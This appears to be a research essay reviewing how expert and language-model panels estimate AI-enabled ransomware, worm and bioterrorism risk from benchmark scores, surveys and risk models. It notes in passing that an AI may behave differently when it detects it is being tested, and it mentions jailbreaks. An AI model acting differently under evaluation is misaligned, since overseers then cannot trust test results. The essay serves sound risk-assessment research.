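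A BountyBench score also depends on the skill being tested, because agents detect, exploit and patch vulnerabilities with very different success. Murray and colleagues put the best AI of autumn 2025 at 12.5%, the score of OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI, and matched that score to a task called Paddle. A score that low is probably for detection. But a gang that uses a flaw someone else has already published only needs to exploit it, and by that measure Claude Code, which exploited 57.5% of the vulnerabilities, was already past the middle of the scale.

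The scores also measure something slightly different from what the experts had in mind. The methodology paper's definition requires the AI to solve the task more than nine times out of ten, but the finished risk model uses the hardest task an AI completes in a single attempt. An AI that solves a task only half the time has an even chance of passing such a test. A tester would need 29 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the true rate is above 90%. An analyst who uses single-attempt scores may therefore pick a value that the experts meant for a more reliable AI.

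The tasks may also be in the wrong order. Murray and colleagues call first-solve time a noisy measure of difficulty, and the best counterexample to it is the pilot's Unbreakable task, which two experts suspected was tedious rather than hard. Tedium slows people more than it slows a program that can try thousands of inputs without tiring, so even a perfect measure of difficulty for humans could misorder the tasks for an AI. One odd task doesn't discredit the measure, but this was one of only five in the pilot.

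### What a puzzle reveals about a phishing email

Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests social engineering (manipulating people, for example with phishing emails), and Murray and colleagues list this among the limitations of their models. They used Cybench for parameters that involve cryptography or creative use of tools, and BountyBench for those that involve exploiting flaws in real systems. For the other parameters, they assumed estimators could extrapolate.

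Amateur phishing, for example, had the largest increase in risk of the nine scenarios from the AI of autumn 2025. The simulated experts attributed the increase to existing models' ability to write personalized emails and gather information about targets. Their estimate therefore seems to rest on what the language model had read about the AI systems of the time, and hardly at all on the benchmark task in the question. That may well have made the estimate more accurate, but it also means that an analyst can't use the curve to estimate how the next AI would affect the risk from phishing, because a higher Cybench score doesn't show that an AI writes more convincing emails.

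Extrapolating from a benchmark score is reasonable as long as an AI's abilities improve together. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that they tend to, so an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping the malware avoid detection. Extrapolation would fail if a developer had trained the AI specially for security work, or had removed its hacking skills but not its persuasiveness.

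Some evidence suggests that the choice of benchmark matters. The human experts' estimates rose more steeply from the easiest task to the hardest on BountyBench than on Cybench. Murray and colleagues suggest that BountyBench may be more relevant to the parameters it was used to estimate, or that the five tasks they chose from it cover a wider range of difficulty. The difference could also arise because those parameters include the numbers of gangs and attempts, where experts had the most room to give large answers. The experts never estimated the same parameter with both benchmarks, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

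Describing the AI by its scores on several benchmarks would help, but it quickly multiplies the questions. Five tasks from each of two benchmarks give 25 combinations for every parameter, so the ransomware model would need 250 estimates from each expert instead of 50. A third benchmark would raise that to 1,250, which is too many to ask of nine busy professionals. A panel of five simulated experts could answer all of them twice for under $300 at GPT-5.1's earlier cost per estimate, which is one of the better arguments for using language models here.

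### When an AI solves every task

Cybench reached saturation, with every task solved, in about two years.

| Date | AI | Cybench tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 12.5% |
| Early 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini | About 20% |
| Autumn 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% or 60% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos | 100% |

Murray and colleagues give both figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and use 55% as the state of the art. The last row comes from *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole's (2026) testimony to a US House subcommittee, in which Meserole said that many public cybersecurity benchmarks are close to saturation. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

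The curve gives the same estimate for every AI that solves all the tasks, even if some are more capable than others. The human experts' curve for the ransom ends at $750,000, so that is the estimate for Claude Mythos and for any later AI that solves every task. Five of the model's ten estimated parameters depend on Cybench, and these now stay at their highest-level values. The other five can still change with BountyBench scores until an AI solves all of that benchmark's tasks too.

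The top of the curve was vague even before any AI reached it. For every other task, the question describes an AI that mostly fails at harder tasks, which limits how capable it can be. For the hardest task there is no such limit, so the question covers both an AI that can barely solve it and one that solves it easily. Two experts could picture very different systems and both answer correctly. This may partly explain why their estimates of quantities differed most for the hardest tasks. For an AI well beyond the benchmark, an analyst should treat the top estimate as a minimum, assuming that more capability never reduces the risk.

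There is a smaller problem at the bottom of the scale, where Murray and colleagues assume that any AI the attackers have in the baseline can't solve even the easiest task the study asked about. They cite GPT-4o, which solved only 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024. But 12.5% is five tasks, so the assumption holds only if the easiest task they chose is harder than those five.

One of SaferAI's requirements was that a benchmark be unsaturated, so the obvious response is to replace Cybench, which would require a new set of questions. The method was appealing because experts would have to produce each curve only once. If benchmarks last two years or less, human panels will struggle to keep up, while a language model can redo the estimates in minutes.

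One advantage of benchmarks is that their scores are fairly predictable. Meserole cites a forecast from early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, would reach 87% in early 2026. The leading models at the start of that year scored around 80%, and Mythos later scored 93%. Such forecasts can give analysts some warning of when AI systems will reach each point on a risk curve.

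### Asking about the damage directly

The critic who told SaferAI's researchers that their narrow questions hide uncertainty proposed instead asking experts directly how much damage they expect in a year, after showing them the AI and everything known about what it can do. The critic doubted that one could tell much about Mythos's likely impact from its benchmark scores, and expected the direct question to work better even if the experts answering the narrow questions got the same full description of the AI.

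The critic's main reason is that some of the largest effects lie outside the chain of attack steps. Attackers react to profits, and companies react to losses. Governments might also intervene, the easiest targets run out, and defenders can use the same AI to find and fix flaws in their own software.

SaferAI's researchers replied that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation of their current approach, and agreed that a static model misses important reactions. They still defended splitting the question, both because narrow questions are easier and because three studies from 1988 to 1996, cited in a standard textbook on elicitation, found that splitting produced better estimates. They conceded that these studies are old, and that combining the parts may lose whatever accuracy the narrow questions gain. They could add links between parameters, such as between profits and the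 number of attacks, but someone would have to estimate every link, and *Open Problems* counts 45 possible pairs among ten parameters.

The dispute combines two separate choices: how much the experts learn about the AI, and whether they estimate the total or its parts. The critic seems clearly right about how much experts should learn when the AI already exists. A full description can include the benchmark scores, so its only real drawback is the time it takes to read. But nobody can write a full description of an AI that doesn't exist yet. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks partly because a hypothetical score lets them ask about future systems.

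An experiment could help with the second choice. Researchers could give two groups of experts only the information available at the start of some past year. One group would answer the direct question by estimating that year's ransomware losses in a particular industry, and the other would estimate the parts. The industry would have to be obscure enough that the experts don't remember its losses, but have records good enough to score their estimates. The first group could also write down the scenario each person had in mind. If the highest and lowest estimates came from people who had imagined different attacks, that would support SaferAI's concern about direct questions. Language models could answer both versions cheaply, and comparing their answers would show how much the form of the question matters, but not which form is more accurate.

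Past data can't settle whether a government would step in during a wave of AI-driven attacks, because there has been no such wave. Data also can't determine how much accuracy is worth giving up for an estimate that others can inspect. A company deciding which defense to improve needs the breakdown more than a regulator who only wants to know whether the total is above a limit.

### GovAI's study of computer worms

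*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), used both kinds of question. It estimated the economic damage from worms, which are malicious programs that spread from computer to computer on their own. It covered only worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. The study estimates that the best-known examples, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused roughly $1 billion and $10 billion of damage in 2017.

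They described the AI by what it would let people do rather than by a benchmark task. They use the term "elite exploit" for code that takes control of a computer remotely, gains high privileges, needs no action from the victim and works on more than 10 million systems. In their scenario, a study at the end of 2025 finds that AI enables 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop such an exploit within three months of full-time work. The AI is free to download and has no safeguards. They chose this ability because past attacks suggest that developing the exploit is the main obstacle. WannaCry and NotPetya both used exploits from the US National Security Agency, and both appeared within about two months after the exploits were leaked.

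Halstead and Righetti ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people and paid participants about $700 on average. Thirteen superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts answered in July and August 2025. Thirteen superforecasters but only four experts answered a second wave that winter. Participants read a 16-page briefing that left out the researchers' estimates. Unlike SaferAI's experts, they didn't discuss their answers or revise them after seeing other people's.

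The table shows the median answers to the two direct questions, both about 2026. The baseline assumes no further progress in AI.

| | Baseline | With the assumed AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage: experts | About 12% | 41% | 3.5 times |
| The same: superforecasters | About 5% | 15% | 3 times |
| Expected damage from all such worms: experts | $15 billion | $67 billion | 4.5 times |
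| The same: superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion | 3.3 times |

Participants also estimated the parts of a simple risk model. For each of five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states, the chance of an attack is the chance that the class is able to launch one multiplied by the chance that someone in it is willing to. If pᵢ is the result for class i, the chance of at least one attack in a year is

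P(attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₅)

Multiplying this by Halstead and Righetti's own estimate of the damage from an attack gives the expected damage from the first major worm. The assumed AI raised that expected damage by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

These results don't clearly favor either side of the dispute over direct questions. Since 2009, major worms of this kind have caused an average of about $1 billion of damage a year. The experts' answers about the chance of a $10 billion attack imply baseline damage of $2.4 billion a year, which is reasonably close. When the same survey asked about all the damage at once, the baseline was $15 billion. Halstead and Righetti find that figure implausible and give it less weight. It may be so high partly because people find tiny probabilities hard to judge. The median expert put the chance of damage between $1 trillion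 and $10 trillion at 0.095%, which on its own adds between $1 billion and $9.5 billion to the expected damage. The wording of a direct question can therefore matter as much as the choice between a direct question and a breakdown. The relative increases were much more consistent, at three to five times on both questions.

Halstead and Righetti present these results as an order-of-magnitude guide. Their 90% intervals for the risk model span a factor of 10 to 100. They consulted experts they could easily reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report. Participants disagreed widely about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level criminals are. They also disagreed about how much safeguards on the AI or a four-month head start for defenders would help, though the median participant expected both to reduce the risk.

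Anyone with the tasks can run Cybench, but experts disagree about what the score means. GovAI's description of the AI has a clearer connection to harm and can't saturate in the same way, but it is much harder to tell when an AI meets it. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in the early 2030s, and the median superforecaster around 2030. Claude Mythos has since produced 181 working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws on which Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti now consider the forecasts conservative and can't rule out that a freely available version of Mythos would meet their condition. One Mythos exploit gave full remote control of a computer with no action from the victim, but only on FreeBSD, an operating system with too few users to qualify. To find out whether Mythos meets the condition, someone would have to run the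 study that the scenario imagines, with real hackers working for three months.

### Richer evidence about an AI

*Open Problems* reports that benchmarks are useful for showing that an AI has an ability, but not for estimating how likely people are to use that ability or how much harm would follow. Besides saturation, workshop participants worried that developers could tune their systems to a benchmark or leave out unfavorable results, and that an AI may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. The report treats expert elicitation partly as a way to make up for weak tests. If so, a better panel would help only to a limited extent, because the questions it is asked don't contain the missing information. The participants wanted benchmarks built for particular attack scenarios and common standards for reporting results.

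They also welcomed cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an AI has to carry out a whole attack. A range would address one of group B's objections in the pilot, that real attacks involve many connected problems at once. But real attacks can last for weeks while defenders respond, so success on a range without active defenders would overstate an AI's chances. Ranges can also become too easy. According to Meserole, a version of GPT-5.5 has already solved a complex one built by the UK AI Security Institute.

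Incident data, by contrast, comes from real criminals and real victims, but the records often leave out the role of AI. *Open Problems* also warns that as AI becomes part of ordinary criminal work, researchers will find fewer attacks carried out without it to use as a baseline. They may then have to measure uplift by recruiting people and giving only some of them the AI.

SaferAI's researchers are working on adding cyber ranges, incident trackers and transcripts of AI systems at work to their risk models. A language model can read thousands of pages of this material far more cheaply than nine professionals can. But a base model has no information about an AI released after its training data ended, except what the prompt contains, so whoever selects the evidence would have a large influence on the estimate. GPT-5.1 lowered its sea-level forecasts for 2300 by a fifth after reading three small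 measurements, and one impressive result from a cyber range might shift a language-model panel's estimate just as much.

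## What has been done for biology?

Nobody appears to have published a study that uses an LLM panel to estimate the parameters of a biological risk model. The published comparisons of LLM panels with human experts cover only cybercrime and ice sheets. Murray and colleagues intended their procedure for biological weapons too, but have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. Biology has human estimates that a panel could be compared with, and one laboratory trial whose result forecasters tried to predict.

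The closest thing to a machine-made estimate is *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (Kim and Potluri, 2025), which doesn't use a panel. Kim and Potluri took weapon-making instructions written by a small open model with weakened safeguards. For each step, they looked up the 20 most similar texts in a collection with known results, partly drawn from benchmarks, and used those results to estimate the step's chance of success. They then multiplied these chances to get the chance of overall success. For one weapon, this gave 1.18%, while two PhD-level raters put it at 16.5%. For another, the method gave 0.82% and the raters 0.5%.

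Two weapons and two raters are too few to judge the method by. Kim and Potluri calculate that errors of about 10% in the steps would change the final score by only about 1%, but this assumes that the errors cancel out instead of all being in the same direction.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's survey

The best human estimates to compare with a language model's come from a survey released in July 2025 and summarized in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The respondents answered again for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a stated level of ability by early 2026.

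The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. This rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests troubleshooting of laboratory experiments. Some other scenarios led to similar increases, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

The biology experts estimated the probability of an epidemic directly from a test score, whereas the cyber experts estimated individual steps of an attack. Each biology expert had to decide privately how many people would try, how many the police would stop and how far a disease would spread. Two experts could therefore both answer 1.5% for different reasons. If an LLM panel gave the same overall estimate, that would be even weaker evidence that it had the individual steps right.

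The survey has the advantage of size. With 46 experts, a 95% confidence interval for the profession's median covers only about the middle third of the answers, compared with almost the whole range for nine experts. However, like the nine, the 46 weren't a random sample.

The institute also asked experts to assume that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus, and the median estimate was 1.25%. This is hard to reconcile with the slightly higher estimate for an AI that does well on a test, because in the influenza scenario millions of people have gained a dangerous skill. Experts may have thought that an AI as good as the best virologists would also help trained scientists, or help with worse diseases than influenza. The difference is also small enough to be noise. But a critic might well call a language model incoherent if it gave these two answers.

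In the influenza scenario, the experts' median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if two safeguards were in place, which would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The first is that AI companies keep their models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's restrictions. The second is a legal requirement that companies that make synthetic DNA screen customers and orders. SaferAI's cyber estimates assume that attackers already have full use of the AI, so a fair comparison would use the biology estimates without safeguards.

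The experts greatly underestimated how fast AI would progress. Most participants didn't expect an AI to match the top virologists on the test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had already done so by April 2025. AI had probably reached a second of the 13 levels too.

### Predicting a laboratory trial

Unlike the cyber studies, a second survey by the institute includes a question about uplift with a known answer. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks that are part of reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several language models from the summer of 2025. Before the results were in, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted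 them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the median predictions with the outcome.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

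The percentages are the share of novices who completed all three tasks. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off for both groups, and Parry and colleagues suggest that forecasting skill may matter more here than knowledge of the field. However, the virologists estimated the uplift, which is the difference between the groups, about as well as the superforecasters did. The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate how well novices would do, both with and without AI.

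The actual result is also less precise than it looks, because the percentages correspond to only five successes among 76 participants and four among 77. The trial rules out the 27% that the median forecaster predicted, but AI could have doubled the novices' chances of success without the trial detecting it.

In the two surveys, experts underestimated how soon an AI would do well on a virology test, then overestimated how much AI would help a novice in a laboratory. However, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a separate study of tasks done on a computer, reports that people with limited bioscience training could perform at or above expert level with the help of language models. The inference gap that divided the two groups in the 2025 cyber pilot therefore also exists in biology, where both sides of it have been measured.

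Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter of forecasters answered 0.005% or less and a quarter answered 1% or more. The last two figures differ by a factor of 200, while the best-known result of the earlier survey is a fivefold increase.

The median of 0.3% is puzzling because it matches the baseline in the earlier survey, even though by the second survey AI had reached the level that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5%. The two surveys had different samples, and some people in the second may not have known about the test result or may have expected better safeguards. Still, the match is a reason to be careful with answers to any question of the form "if an AI could do this, what would the risk be?", including the hardest-task question. People may not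 hold the belief they stated once the condition comes true.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of answers narrowed considerably. But the forecasters had also seen one another's predictions, so some of the narrowing may be due to conformity.

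This trial would be a good test of an LLM panel. Researchers could ask GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, whose training data ended before the trial took place, the same questions that the 77 forecasters answered. They could then compare the panels' answers with the forecasters' answers, and both with the actual result. This would provide only one data point, but the cyber studies have no actual results to compare forecasts with.

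### From an uplift result to an epidemic

Luca Righetti, who co-wrote GovAI's study of computer worms, has built a biological risk model from separate parameters, as SaferAI did for cyberattacks. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers only attackers working alone or in groups of up to five, and counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people. The model is a product of six terms:

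yearly deaths = people with the education and money × share who could make a virus × share who would overcome the practical obstacles × yearly chance that such a person tries × chance that a release becomes an epidemic × deaths if it does

Righetti starts from hypothetical test results that are much closer to the real task than a benchmark score is. In the main scenario, a trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza in a laboratory. A panel of judges also rates attack plans written with the AI's help highly. Without added safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. Expected deaths rise by 12,000 a year, which Righetti values at about $100 billion, the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's safety framework.

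Most of the increase comes from the graduates. Righetti estimates that about 20 million of them worldwide have enough money, and that the AI raises the share who could make the virus from 1% to 11%. Only about 150,000 people with enough money have a doctorate in laboratory biology, and the share of them who could make the virus rises from 20% to 40%. A benchmark that compares an AI with expert virologists is therefore a poor guide to how much the AI helps non-experts, which is the parameter that matters most in this model.

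Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's report and gave their own values for the parameters. They are the closest biological counterpart to the ransomware panel. Their medians imply a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, though Righetti's figures may have anchored theirs.

| Estimate | What counts as an epidemic | Assumed result | Yearly risk without it | Yearly risk with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
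| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Human-caused, over 100,000 deaths | AI matches the top virologists on a test | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| The same | The same | AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 0.3% | 1.25% |
| Parry and colleagues, all forecasters | Human-caused, at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 25% of novices with AI complete the core tasks, against 5% without | 0.3% | 0.7% |
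| Righetti | Lone attackers, over 10,000 deaths | An extra 10% of graduates can make a virus, and AI helps with planning | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Righetti's reviewers | The same | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% |

All five increases are between 0.4 and 1.2 percentage points, a narrow range given how different the questions are. But the estimates aren't independent. Righetti used the institute's survey as one source for the parameters, and the institute helped run the survey of reviewers. The uncertainty around each estimate is also much larger than the differences between them. For example, Righetti's 90% range for the risk with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%.

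Righetti's model is more useful than the institute's headline question for testing an LLM panel, because it would show which parameter a disagreement comes from. Righetti reports that the institute's survey also included questions closely related to the individual parameters, so the survey can help with this too.

### What makes biology harder

SaferAI could start its ransomware model from counts of gangs, attacks and payments, but there are almost no past biological attacks to count. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of recent attacks puts an upper limit on the risk, but the limit is loose. Fifty years without an event would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly risk above about 6%, which is four times the highest median in the table. Future experience will also be slow to help. The chance of seeing no such epidemic in the next 20 years is 94% if the true risk is 0.3%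 a year, and still 74% if it is 1.5%.

Righetti had to fill some gaps with distant comparisons. To estimate how long a would-be attacker keeps trying before giving up, Righetti drew on sources including terrorist plots and the institute's survey, whose median answers implied that only about 5% of those who put in a month of effort would continue for a year. As a rough check, Righetti also looked at how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. A language model can easily produce such comparisons, but it has no better way than a person to tell which apply.

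The cyber studies' good results on probabilities may not carry over to biology either. The ransomware panels' estimates had little room to differ because the baseline probabilities were high, but a probability of 0.3% can rise a hundredfold. In that respect it is more like the number of gangs, for which the two language models that Lorenz and Fritz tested gave widely different estimates.

How the answers are combined also matters more with numbers this small. If three experts answered 0.005%, 0.3% and 1%, the lower quartile, median and upper quartile from Parry and colleagues' survey, their arithmetic mean would be 0.44%. Their geometric mean would be 0.11%, about a quarter of that. Both SaferAI and Lorenz and Fritz use the arithmetic mean for LLM panels.

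Researchers also lack an agreed list of the steps in a biological attack. The steps in the cyber models came from MITRE ATT&CK, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that no equivalent exists for biological risks. Two teams could split the same attack into different steps, and nobody could then compare their estimates step by step. It may also be harder to find people to check the results. Murray and colleagues expect fewer experts to know both biology and AI than both cybersecurity and AI, because biology has less in common with AI.

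A further difficulty is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up at a laboratory bench and rarely write down. If it is a major barrier, an AI could answer every written question correctly and still be little help to a novice. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute its importance, citing among other evidence a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. But making an explosive is a different skill from growing a virus, and one success doesn't show how many others would fail. Active Site's trial fits the view that tacit knowledge matters, but it tested only models from mid-2025. The forecasters who saw its results expect 11% of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2030.

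Language models are at a particular disadvantage on this question because the text they learn from lacks tacit knowledge. A panel of them may underestimate the barrier tacit knowledge poses because few people have described it, or overestimate it because many papers mention that it exists. A virologist can at least remember how long it took to learn a technique, but the virologists in Parry and colleagues' survey still expected novices to do far better than the novices actually did.

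Some of the relevant information is also secret. Righetti suggests that national security agencies may have private data on how many people want to carry out such an attack, and checked the estimated number of capable people against a consulting firm's unpublished work. Public reviews of dangerous research leave out sensitive details. A base model trained on public text won't have this information, and an analyst can't simply paste it into a prompt. Secrecy also makes the estimates harder to check. Lorenz and Fritz discovered the mix-up over the ransom question by reading the models' reasoning, but in biology, a step-by-step account of how an AI could help an attacker might be too dangerous to publish. Outsiders would then have to trust the numbers without seeing the reasons for them.

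Finally, a language model may refuse to answer. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) reports Meta's claim that its Muse Spark model has a 98% refusal rate for bioweapons. Estimating the chance that a step succeeds is a different kind of request, and it is unclear how often models would refuse it too. But SaferAI's procedure first has the model break a task into steps and list the skills each one needs, which in biology could easily look like a request for help. For the laboratory trial, Active Site used some models with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Researchers running a biological LLM panel may need similar access from the AI companies, because refusals could otherwise leave the most answers missing for the most dangerous scenarios.
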